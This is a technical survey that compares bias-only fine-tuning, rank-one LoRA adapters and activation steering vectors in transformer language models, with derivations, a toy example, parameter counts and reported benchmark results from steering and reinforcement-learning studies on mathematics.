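# When Small Fine-Tunes Act as Steering Vectors: Biases, Rank-One Adapters and Single Directions

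## How biases, rank-one adapters and steering vectors are related

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task, and full fine-tuning changes every weight.

Much smaller changes can also alter what a model does. A developer can train only the network's additive constants, called biases, or add a rank-one adapter, a correction built from two vectors, to a weight matrix. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. Engineers developed the small fine-tunes mostly to save memory, while steering came out of interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In 2026, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues) was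 still arguing that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model.

A small fine-tune and a steering vector are exactly the same operation in one case and only similar in others. The difference matters for understanding what fine-tuning did, because if the whole change amounts to one added vector, a researcher can study that vector instead of billions of weights.

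### Inside a layer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The number of entries in the vector, d, is the model's width.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, scores each query against the keys of the tokens it can see, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. Several such "heads" run side by side, and an output projection, which is one more matrix, maps their results back to width d. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) then treats each token separately. It maps the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function there,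 and maps the result back with an output projection of its own. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write the layer of a typical current model as

Y = X + MHA(LN(X))

Z = Y + MLP(LN(Y))

where X is the residual stream that enters the layer, MHA is multi-head attention, and Z goes on to the next layer. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Here it acts on what goes into each block and leaves what comes out alone, a detail that turns out to matter a good deal.

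After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to any internal vector to show which tokens get the highest scores. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). A probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual form, p = sigmoid(θ·x), where x is the activation and θ is the probe direction.

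Studies in this field often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, or reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In this kind of RL, the model samples several answers to each problem, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that problem.

### Four small changes

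A linear step in a network computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is the bias, an additive constant. Bias-only fine-tuning freezes W and trains b:

Wz + b → Wz + (b + Δb)

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) gave the method its best-known name and tested it on BERT, an older model that encodes text for classification. They trained every bias term, plus a new classifier on top. The biases make up 0.09% of the smaller BERT's parameters and 0.08% of the larger one's. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the smaller model averaged 82.4 with BitFit and 82.3 with full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning did better on a question-answering task when there was plenty of training data.

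Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the bias alone and corrects the matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced W₀x by

W₀x + BAx

with W₀ frozen. B is a tall thin matrix with r columns and A is a short wide one with r rows, and r is the rank of the update. Training starts with A random and B at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and a constant α/r scales the correction. Afterwards the product BA can go straight into W₀, at no extra cost when the model runs. Hu and colleagues took their cue from evidence that fine-tuning needs only a few effective dimensions. On GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. That is a rank-one adapter.

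Contrastive steering vectors need no training. *Activation Addition*, the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes the difference between a model's activations on two opposed prompts, "love" and "hate" for instance, and adds it to the residual stream on other prompts. Later work averages over many pairs. The current formula, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), is

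v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)], then h → h + αv

where h(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two members of pair i, and α sets the strength.

A trained steering vector s takes the same additive form, h → h + s, but gradient descent finds s while the weights stay frozen. Li and colleagues were already citing both trained and hand-selected steering vectors in 2023. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with RL on mathematics problems and often came close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Their code adds the same s at every token in every text, so s is literally a bias term.

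### The exact relations

Write x for the residual stream as it enters the MLP block, and let MLP(x) include the normalisation at the block's entrance. The layer's output is x + MLP(x). Now add a bias b to the MLP's output projection. The output becomes

x + MLP(x) + b

and this is exactly what a steering vector b at the end of the layer produces. There is no approximation here and no condition on the size of b. Every later layer receives the same numbers either way, so the model's predictions agree on every input.

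Many current models have no bias at that point in the network. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the gated MLP in Llama, Gemma and Qwen as three matrices with no additive constants. Training a steering vector in such a model amounts to adding the missing bias, initialized at zero, and training it.

For a rank-one adapter, let z be the vector inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity and before the output projection W. Updating W by b aᵀ gives

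(W + b aᵀ)z = Wz + (a·z)b

The extra term is the fixed vector b multiplied by a gain, a·z, which depends on the token and its context and can be large, zero or negative. A rank-one adapter on the output projection is therefore a steering vector with an input-dependent gain. The vector a determines when and how strongly the adapter steers, and b determines the direction. If a·z were the same for every token, the adapter would be an ordinary steering vector. A rank-r adapter has r fixed directions, each with its own gain. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues make the same comparison, between h + s and h + BA·z, and interpret LoRA as steering in which each token gets its own offset.

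A change to a bias is also a rank-one update, in a slightly stretched sense. If we append a constant 1 to z, we can write Wz + b as one wider matrix, with b as its last column, times the longer vector. Changing b then changes only that column, which is a rank-one change. Its input vector picks out the constant 1, so its gain is always 1.

Adding the same vector to the residual stream at every token can still affect the output differently from token to token, because the later layers and the final conversion to probabilities are nonlinear. For example, raising a word's logit by a fixed amount changes its probability a lot if the word was already fairly likely, but hardly at all if another word had nearly all the probability.

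### Two tokens in three dimensions

Suppose a toy model has width 3 and its MLP has three inner units. The unmodified layer outputs (1, 0, 2) for token 1 and (0, 3, 1) for token 2. The vectors inside the MLP for these tokens are z₁ = (3, 1, 2) and z₂ = (0, 1, 4). Let b = (0.5, 0, −1).

Adding b as a bias on the output projection moves both tokens by the same amount. Token 1 goes to (1.5, 0, 1) and token 2 goes to (0.5, 3, 0).

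As half of a rank-one adapter, b needs a partner; let a = (1, −1, 0). The gains are

a·z₁ = 3 − 1 = 2 and a·z₂ = 0 − 1 = −1

so token 1 moves by 2b = (1, 0, −2) and ends at (2, 0, 0), while token 2 moves by −b = (−0.5, 0, 1) and ends at (−0.5, 3, 2). Both shifts lie on one line, but the cosine similarity between them is −1. The adapter pushes one token toward whatever b stands for and the other token away from it.

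The best constant approximation to this adapter in the least-squares sense is its average shift, 0.5b, which misses the shift at each token by 1.5 times the length of b. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from LoRA adapters by averaging out the input dependence in a similar way. The error this introduces depends on how much the gain varies, and the toy example is close to the worst case. Weight updates generally resemble a shift of activations only approximately, and Adila and colleagues' first-order argument for the resemblance assumes that the changes are small.

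### Where the identity breaks

In BERT, the model on which BitFit was first tested, a bias on the MLP's output projection does not act as a fixed steering vector. BERT adds a block's output to the residual stream and then normalises the sum, subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation, both of which differ between tokens. If the toy layer ended with such a step, the bias b would move token 1 by about (1.07, −0.11, −0.96) and token 2 by about (0.56, 0.06, −0.62), so the shift would vary in both size and direction. The normalisation's own bias is an exact steering vector, because it is added last and reaches the residual stream unchanged. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as a bias change in any linear step of the network, and a footnote sets layer normalisation aside for simplicity. That simplification makes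 no difference for the output projection of a model that normalises only a block's inputs, but in BERT it leaves out the step that stops the bias from acting as a steering vector.

A bias c on the attention block's output is a constant too, but it arrives halfway through the layer. Li and colleagues used this spot. They shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along directions that went with truthful answers, observed that the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer between attention and MLP, and wrote that vector into the bias of the attention output projection. They even released an edited Llama 2 with the intervention built in. So the identity with a mid-layer steering vector is exact. It fails for a vector at the end of the layer, since the MLP takes the shifted stream as its input and the total shift is

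c + MLP(x + c) − MLP(x)

where the last two terms depend on x. A constant added to every value vector ends up in the same place as c. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of the values moves by exactly that constant, wherever the head attends. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues rely on this fact when they trace a vector's route through the last block of a Qwen model.

A bias acts at every token position, including those in the prompt, while much steering acts only at selected positions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes adding the vector at every position after the prompt but not in the prompt itself. It also describes the older Activation Addition as working on the first token position, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* injects its vector only at the position just before the answer. No bias can reproduce these methods. Its changes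 to the prompt also affect later tokens, which attend to earlier ones. A rank-one adapter could come closer if some a made the gain nearly zero on the prompt.

Rank-one updates to the query and key matrices work differently, because they change which tokens a head attends to. Adding b aᵀ to a head's query matrix changes the query of a token with input u by (a·u)b. Here b has the width of the head and never enters the residual stream. It changes the score against each key k by an amount proportional to (a·u)(b·k), and the softmax function turns the new scores into new attention weights. The head then adds a different mixture of values from the context to the residual stream, so the direction of the change depends on the text. A rank-one update to the key matrix works the same way, with the roles of query and key exchanged. A rank-one update to the value matrix, by contrast, adds a fixed direction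 per head, scaled by the average of a·u over the tokens the head attends to.

Query and key biases have different effects. A query bias redirects attention by raising the scores of all keys that point in its direction. In BERT, a key bias has no effect because it adds the same number to every score for a given query, which does not change the softmax output. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the key biases in their trained models had not changed at all.

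### Do biases and steering vectors train differently?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe a steering vector as similar to BitFit with a single bias, for example on the output projection of attention or of the MLP. But they note that a bias enters before the residual connection, which adds a block's output to the stream, whereas a steering vector usually enters after it. They conclude that the gradient flow differs, and they offer a lemma in support, although two parameters with identical effects should receive identical gradients (the derivatives that training follows).

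The lemma places the bias b inside a block, where y = Wh + b and the layer's output is h + f(y). Let g be the gradient of the loss at that output. The gradient for a steering vector added there is g, times a fixed strength α if there is one. For the bias, Wu and colleagues arrive at WᵀJᵀg, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, but the factor Wᵀ is a mistake. They note in their own derivation that y changes one for one with b, so the chain rule gives Jᵀg. A factor Wᵀ belongs in the gradient for h, because W multiplies h and not b.

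In a model that normalises only a block's inputs, there is no f after the MLP's output projection. The result goes straight into the sum, so J is the identity matrix and the bias receives exactly g. A constant can be added before or after the residual connection with the same result, because x + (MLP(x) + b) and (x + MLP(x)) + b are equal. Adila and colleagues distinguish steering right after the MLP from steering after the residual connection, but the site matters for their adapters because they compute the shift from the activation there. With the same starting point and optimiser, a bias and a steering vector would take the same steps throughout training. Weight decay could separate them if the model's original bias is not zero, since it would shrink the whole bias and not just the change.

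So the claim is wrong for the MLP output bias in a model of this kind. It is right for the attention output bias if that bias is compared with a steering vector at the end of the layer, because the gradient then has a second term that comes through the MLP. It is right for query biases and for biases on the MLP's inner units, where f is nonlinear. It is also right for the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments, though not for the reason the lemma gives. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so even an output bias passes through a normalisation.

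### Counting parameters

In a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, one steering vector per layer adds 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model, matching the figure Sinii and colleagues give for their trained vectors. A rank-one adapter needs an output vector and an input vector, so its size depends on the dimensions of the matrix it modifies. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has these dimensions and an inner MLP width of 14,336, an adapter on one MLP output projection has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers.

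| What training changes | Parameters | Share of 8 billion | What it adds to a token at each changed layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% | a constant |
| Steering vector at every layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% | a constant |
| Rank-one adapter on every MLP output projection | 589,824 | 0.0074% | one direction, variable gain |
| Rank-four adapter on the same matrices | 2,359,296 | 0.029% | four directions, four gains |
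| The same matrices in full | 1,879,048,192 | 23% | any direction |

In the table, updates with fewer parameters have simpler effects, but only because all the rows concern the same place in the layer. BitFit shows that a small update elsewhere can have a more complicated effect. When Ben-Zaken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the biases that changed most were those on the queries and on the MLP's inner units. Both updates are tiny, but they come before a nonlinearity, so neither adds a constant vector to the residual stream. Training only the classifier on top gave the smaller BERT an average GLUE score of 62.1. Training the query biases as well, 0.01% of the model, raised the average to 76.6, and adding the inner MLP biases raised it to 81.1, close to the 82.4 reached by training all the biases.

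## When a larger weight update acts like a shift of activations

BitFit's query biases are a tiny update with a complicated effect. Conversely, fine-tuning can change millions of numbers in a matrix and do little more than add the same vector to every token's activations. Whether it does so depends on both the update and the activations that the matrix multiplies.

### How much of an update is constant

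Take one linear step in a network and any change ΔW to its matrix, of whatever rank. For a token with input vector z, the step's output shifts by ΔWz. Let μ be the mean of z over the tokens of some body of text. Then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

ΔWμ is the same for every token, so it is a steering vector. The remainder, ΔW(z − μ), varies from token to token and averages zero. The cross term therefore vanishes when we average the squared length of the shift:

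mean |ΔWz|² = |ΔWμ|² + mean |ΔW(z − μ)|²

and the constant's share of the squared shift is

|ΔWμ|² / mean |ΔWz|²

No other constant leaves a smaller squared error, since ΔWμ is the mean of the shifts. For a rank-one update b aᵀ, every shift is b times the gain a·z. The length of b cancels, and the share becomes

(mean gain)² / mean(gain²)

If the gain averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.06, its mean square is 1.0036, so the constant's share is 1/1.0036, or about 99.6%. A steering vector could then replace the adapter with almost no loss. If the gain averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the share is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. The toy adapter of the previous section, with gains of 2 and −1, has a share of 0.25/2.5, or 10%.

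Rank does not appear in the general formula. A full-rank update can produce an almost entirely constant shift if its inputs vary little around their mean, and a rank-one update has a constant share of zero if a is perpendicular to μ.

The share depends on the text because μ does. It also measures length rather than behaviour. An adapter with a gain of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a share of 0.1%, but that one token may determine what the model does next.

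### Nearly constant activations

An informal argument holds that a rank-one adapter can in practice imitate any steering vector. Suppose the activations z have a large component that hardly changes between inputs, so that u·z is always within 6% of c for some unit vector u. With a = u/c, the gain a·z is 1 ± 0.06, and b can be any steering vector. This adapter needs no training, since a and b can be written directly into the weights.

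The best-known constants inside language models do not quite fit the argument. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of entries in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest averaged 2,556.8 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 5.5% of the mean. Replacing these entries with their means left the model's perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how badly it predicts text, unchanged at 5.47. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite, so the model depends on these entries but not on their variation between texts.

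But these entries occur at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. An adapter that reads such an entry has a gain near 1 at those tokens and near 0 elsewhere. If one token in 4,096 carries the entry, the constant's share is about 1/4,096. This adapter would act like the older Activation Addition method, which acts at the first position, rather than like a vector added at every token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the whole hidden state at such a token keeps nearly the same direction across tasks, but this finding still applies only to particular tokens.

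A better candidate is the mean itself. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, came across it while looking for ways to train models with four-bit numbers. In the inputs to a late MLP block of a Qwen3-0.6B model, almost every token's vector had a positive cosine similarity with the mean vector. The mean also nearly coincided with the direction along which the activations were largest overall, and it generally grew as training went on. Cao and colleagues measure its strength by

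R = |μ| / √(mean |z|²)

R² is also a baseline for the constant's share. If the entries of ΔW were independent random numbers of equal variance, the expected value of |ΔWv|² would be proportional to |v|² for any vector v, so the constant would account for R² of the expected squared shift.

An adapter can produce a nearly constant shift even if no single component of z is nearly constant. Suppose z has 4,096 independent entries, each with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. An adapter whose gain is just one entry has the 4% share from the earlier example. If the gain is instead the average of all the entries, its mean is still 0.2 but its standard deviation falls to 1/64, which raises the share to about 99.4%. Averaging helps less with real activations because they are correlated, but a nonzero mean spread over many entries can still be enough to make the shift nearly constant.

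This establishes what an adapter could do. What training makes it do depends on the gradient. For N tokens with inputs z and loss gradients g at the output, the gradient of the weight matrix is the sum of the products g zᵀ, and Cao and colleagues split it exactly:

Σ g zᵀ = N ḡ μᵀ + Σ (g − ḡ)(z − μ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the mean of g. The term N ḡ μᵀ is a rank-one update that reads the mean activation and writes the mean gradient. In plain gradient descent, a task that calls for a similar push at every token makes ḡ large, and the update starts out with a large constant part. If different tokens need opposite pushes, ḡ is close to zero and the constant part nearly disappears.

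Narrow fine-tunes leave such a constant behind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. An AI agent given the average differences in activations could identify that subject, even when the comparison was with the raw pretrained model and so also included the effects of chat training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the averaging method, which is to run both models on generic text unrelated to the fine-tuning and average the difference at each of the first few token positions. Adding a multiple of that average to the model's activations pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. This shows that a meaningful constant exists, but not that it makes up most of the update. It does in some trained LoRAs, as the experiments on out-of-context reasoning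 below show.

### From one layer to a whole network

Most fine-tunes change many matrices at once, with nonlinear steps between them, so the formula for one linear step no longer covers the whole effect. *First-Order Steering* handles this case with a Taylor expansion. Multiply an adapter by a strength t, so that t = 0 is the base model and t = 1 the fine-tuned one, and let h(x, t) be the activation at some layer for input x. Then

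h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + t·h′(x) + r(t)

where h′(x) is the derivative with respect to t at t = 0. It still depends on the input, so the method averages it over a sample of M inputs:

v = (1/M) Σ h′(xₘ)

This average is the steering vector. With several adapters, each with its own strength, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. Each column of the averaged Jacobian is the steering vector for one adapter. To combine behaviours, one adds the columns.

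The method makes an error by cutting off the expansion and another by averaging. The cut-off error satisfies

|r(t)| ≤ (t²/2) Σᵢ max |∂²hᵢ/∂t²|

where the sum runs over the entries of h and the maximum over strengths between 0 and t. The mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2. L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample, and Q is an upper limit on how fast the derivative changes with the input. Both bounds involve second derivatives of the same function, so a small Hessian, the matrix of all these second derivatives, keeps both errors small.

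An adapter on a single MLP output projection shows how this relates to the constant's share. The adapter shifts the layer's output by exactly tΔWz, which is linear in t, so there is no cut-off error. The steering vector is ΔWμ, and the averaging error is the remainder, which varies between tokens. With adapters on successive matrices, later adapters act on results already changed by earlier ones, which adds terms in t² and higher powers.

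The experiments used rank-8 adapters and three styles: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and writing in ornate, archaic language. At a single layer, vectors derived from the plain sum of the adapters produced the requested styles in 42.6% of cases on average across three models, compared with 27.4% for contrastive vectors. A merging method from *First-Order Steering*, which adds correction terms to keep the second derivatives small, raised the average to 46.4%. One of its penalties, the size of the covariance of the first-order shift divided by the shift's mean square, is closely related to the constant's share. For shifts along a single line, the penalty equals one minus that share.

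Comparing the vectors with the adapters themselves is more informative. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the requested style, first for the summed adapters and then for the constant vectors derived from them and added at every layer.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8 → 69.8 | 98.5 → 89.2 | 87.0 → 70.2 | 89.4 → 76.4 |
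| Mistral-7B | 77.5 → 0.3 | 91.2 → 64.1 | 61.3 → 33.4 | 76.7 → 32.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 62.3 → 0.3 | 93.2 → 55.9 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 68.5 → 33.7 |

Constant vectors keep most of the effect on Qwen, but the analogies vanish on the other two models. This failure looks more like accumulated error than evidence that an analogy, which has to fit the question, needs a shift that varies with the input. Qwen produced analogies with constant vectors, and Mistral's rate was 17.1% with a vector at one layer but 0.3% with vectors at every layer. Some behaviours do seem impossible to produce with any constant vector, but a failed first-order translation cannot establish this, because training might find a better vector.

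### Where the shift enters

Adila and colleagues start from the other end and ask where an added shift has to go if it is to do the work of fine-tuning. Most of their shifts depend on the activation h:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices and φ is either a nonlinear function or nothing at all. Let m be the vector inside an MLP and W_d its output projection. To first order, fine-tuning the MLP changes its output by

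ΔW_d m + W_d Δm

A shift added before the MLP can imitate W_d Δm, but it cannot generally produce ΔW_d m. A shift added to the MLP's output can supply both, but it still misses changes in the rest of the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP and carries the attention block's output. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output. A shift added after the layer covers both the MLP's output and the part of the stream that bypasses it.

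Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, consider the extreme case where W_d is zero. The MLP then outputs zero for every token, so any shift computed from that output is constant. A shift computed after the whole layer can still vary, because it takes the full residual stream as input. Only input-dependent shifts have this advantage.

Adila and Cooper also subtracted a base model's hidden states from those of its fine-tuned version, layer by layer. The differences lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but a low-rank shift need not be linear in its input, let alone constant. When they replaced the differences with the best linear function of the hidden state, the result matched the fine-tuned model no better than ReFT, an earlier method that trains low-rank linear shifts.

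Training the shift directly is easier than copying it. With rank-8 adapters at every layer, Adila and colleagues came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. Those adapters depend on the input. For the constant case one has to look at their variant with a single trained vector per layer:

| Model | One constant vector per layer | Rank-one adapter per layer |
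| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

The numbers are average gaps to full fine-tuning in percentage points. Letting the gain vary helped on three of the four models, though usually by only about a point. Most of Qwen's shortfall came from ListOps, a test of nested list operations, where the constant trailed full fine-tuning by 11.8 points. The rank-one adapter trailed by 13.5 points, while rank 8 closed most of the gap. So the difficulty on that task came from using a single direction rather than from keeping the gain constant.

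### Functions that neither method can express alone

Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and input-dependent steering express different functions. They model a layer as x + WF(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function, and allow a change δW to the weights and a linear steering matrix δh:

(I + δh)(x + (W + δW)F(x))

Fine-tuning alone can reweight F(x) but leaves x unchanged. Steering alone must apply the same multiplication to both x and WF(x). Using both methods allows almost any linear combination of the two terms.

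In a one-dimensional example, let F(x) be x for positive x and 0 otherwise, let W be 1, and suppose the layer should output the absolute value of x. Fine-tuning gives x + αF(x), which is −1 at x = −1 whatever α is. Steering gives β(x + F(x)), which is 2β at x = 1 and −β at x = −1, so the outputs cannot both be positive. Using both methods can give −x + 2F(x), which is exactly the absolute value. Adding a constant steering vector c alone also fails, because it gives 2 + c and −1 + c at these two points, which cannot both be 1. The result assumes that F stays fixed. Fine-tuning the weights inside F could remove this limitation if F can then represent x itself.

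Combining a LoRA with a steering adapter brought a small gain. When Adila and colleagues trained the two together, both tended towards the same directions, so the researchers constrained their outputs to orthogonal subspaces. Across three models and three benchmarks, this constrained combination beat unconstrained joint training in seven of nine cases. Compared with full fine-tuning, the adapter alone and LoRAs of rank 8 and 16, it scored best in three cases, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied for best in two and lost in four. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B scored 38.8% with the combination, 38.3% with the rank-16 LoRA and 37.0% with full fine-tuning. On Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns, Llama 3.2 1B scored 59.3% with the combination and 64.3% with the rank-16 LoRA.

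### One direction from attention

For updates to the attention block there is an exact result, in a simplified setting. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Token i then receives

Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) W_O W_V zⱼ

where q and k are queries and keys, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Adding b aᵀ to the value matrix contributes

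[Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(a·zⱼ)] W_O b

The bracketed term is a single number and W_O b is a fixed vector, so every shift lies along W_O b, whatever the data. A rank-one update to the output matrix likewise shifts activations along b. The gain can still vary, so the formula for the constant's share still applies. With several heads, there is one such direction per head.

The same update to the query matrix contributes

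(a·zᵢ) W_O W_V Σⱼ (b·kⱼ) zⱼ

As with softmax attention, the direction now depends on the context. The shift will look like steering along a fixed direction if the tokens whose keys match b are much the same in every prompt, but not in varied text. Consistent with this, query and key updates in the experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* produced shifts less concentrated in one direction and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. These updates still mattered when all the attention matrices were trainable, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output updates. *MetaSteer* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence on context by putting low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices instead of adding a fixed vector.

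### Similar responses to strength

Xu and colleagues put weight updates, LoRA and steering into one equation:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. A steering vector changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and ordinary fine-tuning may change both. The shared notation does not make the methods equivalent, so Xu and colleagues compared how models respond as the strength grows.

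They paired completions that expressed a concept with completions that expressed its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of one over the other. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either of them, a proxy for its ability to give a sensible answer at all. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, all three kinds of change gave similar curves. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, Gemma's combined score after supervised training was 1.45 out of 2 with a steering vector, 1.52 with LoRA and 1.45 with a full update to one MLP output projection.

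Xu and colleagues explain the curves by supposing that activations normally lie near a curved surface, and that a strong push in any direction takes them off it, into regions that later layers cannot decode. Their formulas fit the measurements with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weak evidence that the surface exists. Matching curves also don't imply matching activations. Two methods could produce the same average preference at every strength while one of them moved individual tokens in opposite directions, as the adapter in the toy model did.

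## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii and colleagues tested how much a vector that is the same at every token can improve written solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one vector at the end of each layer, using a reward for correct answers. Such a vector seems poorly suited to the task, because a solution can run to hundreds of tokens and the right next step depends on the problem.

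The paper has two versions with different experiments. The early version, from May 2025, covers four models and two sets of problems. The later version, published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, covers seven models and six benchmarks.

### The early version

For each problem x, the model samples N solutions at temperature 1, which means that it draws every token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. A solution yᵢ earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it gives the correct answer inside a LaTeX box, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average reward for that problem gives the solution's advantage, aᵢ, and the vectors s then take a step of size η:

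s → s + η Σ aᵢ ∇ₛ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability of the whole solution. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each of those has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the problem contributes nothing. The vectors start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with a rank-4 LoRA on each layer's MLP output projection. They used GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, which consists of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy over eight sampled solutions per problem, for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

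| Model and problems | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
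| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The base model's score of 0.6% is a poor measure of what it can do, because a correct answer outside the box counts as wrong and, at temperature 1, sampling one unlikely token can derail a long solution. Some of the rise to 73.8% must come from fixing these two problems rather than from learning arithmetic.

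Sinii and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other collection, which makes 16 comparisons in all. The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and fell short in ten, by up to 6.9 points. Most of the wins came from the smallest general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They attribute these wins to a regularising effect of training so few numbers. It is at least as likely that full fine-tuning was poorly tuned, since they say they tried only a narrow range of training settings, and full fine-tuning can change a model in far more ways than adding constant vectors can.

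LoRA beat the vectors in nine of the ten cases where the vectors fell short of full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning in only two of them, both with Llama models trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, so the paper's statement that LoRA always bridges the gap is too strong. Sinii and colleagues suspect that the vectors fall behind because they add the same offset at every token. The comparison cannot confirm this, because a rank-4 LoRA has both a variable gain and three more directions per layer. Separating the effects of these two differences would require a rank-one adapter.

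### The EMNLP version

For the later version, the researchers trained on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and tested on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. *Think small*, a conference poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, gives the averages below. Recovery is the share of full fine-tuning's gain over the base model that the vectors reproduce.

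| Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 107% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

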